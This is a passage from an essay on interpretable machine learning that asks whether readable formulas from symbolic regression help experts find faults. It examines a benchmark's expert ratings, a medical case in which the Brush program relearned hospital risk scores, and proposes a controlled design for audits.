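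The competition provides little evidence about whether written-out formulas help people find faults. Only one expert rated the formulas, and that expert was also a co-author of the paper. The expert saw each formula next to its accuracy, simplicity score and a plot of its predictions, so a high rating could reflect a good fit as much as a sensible formula. The published scores combine trust with accuracy and simplicity, so they don't show how much the expert trusted each program's formulas. The organisers also didn't plant any errors for the expert to find.

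De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that manual inspection is difficult even for an expert, who must first decide what makes a model interpretable. Comparing models in pairs might give more consistent judgements than rating each one, but for eight programs and three targets, an expert would need to make 84 comparisons instead of 24 ratings. The 2025 update of SRBench by Aldeia and colleagues focuses on accuracy, size and energy use.

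In a more detailed example from medicine, Aldeia, Romano and colleagues used their program Brush to relearn two scores that hospitals use to identify patients in danger. The data were 10,000 emergency records with 77 variables, and the labels came from the scores' own rules rather than from what later happened to the patients. The test therefore shows whether Brush can recover a known rule, not whether it can predict who will deteriorate.

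One of the two was the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score, which adds up points for breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure and age. Patients with at least 12 points counted as high risk. The researchers chose a formula with 62 nodes and interpreted it themselves. Its accuracy averaged 99% across the high-risk and low-risk groups.

When they read it, they noticed that one branch depends on oxygen saturation, which the score doesn't use, and they call this a possible artifact. The branch contains −189.94 divided by the saturation, which is about −1.9 at a saturation of 98% and −2.4 at 80%. The formula therefore lowers a patient's predicted risk when the patient is short of oxygen. This is the same kind of error as the asthma rule, and anyone who knows what oxygen saturation means can see it.

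The formula also has a fault that the researchers did not report. Its first rule classifies anyone with a breathing rate of at least 21 as high risk, which they describe as consistent with the original score. But the score gives only 8 points for a rate of 21 to 23. A 40-year-old with a rate of 22 and a normal heart rate and blood pressure is therefore low risk under the score and high risk under the formula. A reader can find this fault in a minute by comparing the formula with the table of points, but the researchers missed it.

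Their formula for the other score, a simplified version of the Modified Early Warning Score, includes the number of times a patient was in hospital in the past year. That score doesn't use this number either. The researchers mention it as part of the formula's logic and don't call it an error.

Experiments that measure how well people find faults in formulas or KAN plots appear to be rare, even among work from 2025 and 2026. The study of Steerling-8B's concept labels tested whether names matched lists of words, not whether readers could find mistakes in the model. To help readers, *Evolving Explanations* has a language model explain a formula in words, then checks the explanation by translating it back into a formula and comparing that with the original. This can catch false explanations, but readers may still misunderstand an accurate explanation.

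### Specialists with time and tools

Defenders of readable models can reply that the apartment experiments were too unlike an audit. The participants earned between $1 and $2.50 for estimating the prices of one apartment after another, whereas auditors are trained specialists who have days or weeks to look for faults in the model itself.

The experiments lend some support to this reply. To design the unusual apartments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked at the same coefficients that distracted the participants, saw that the model gave bathrooms too much weight, and invented an apartment with too many of them. They write that this would have been harder with a black box.

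With enough time, a specialist could look at all 4,456 terms of the hospital readmission model. At one minute per term, this would take a little over nine working days, which is reasonable for an audit, although a minute may be too short to judge what an unfamiliar drug indicates about a patient. Specialists can also use software, including interval checks and interactive programs such as *rEGGression* (2025), which helps users explore many candidate formulas.

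But expertise doesn't guarantee that a reader will find a model's faults. The Brush team included a specialist in laboratory medicine and had a formula that fits on half a page, yet still described its first rule as consistent with the score. Many audits also require both subject knowledge and mathematical skill, which few people combine. A doctor who knows that low oxygen is dangerous may not see how a negative number divided by the saturation changes as the saturation falls.

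In a fair test, researchers would give specialists models with planted faults and let all of them run the models on any inputs, but show the formulas to only half of the specialists. The researchers could then count the faults each group found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it took. If both groups did equally well, the formulas would have added little to what the specialists could learn from running the models.

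In the third apartment experiment, people gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and the coefficients did no harm. Auditors could take a similar precaution by listing how each input ought to affect the output before they open a formula. For the pneumonia model, a doctor would probably have written that asthma raises the risk. A program can then check the formula against every item on the list, and the auditor can spend the remaining time on the parts that the list doesn't cover.
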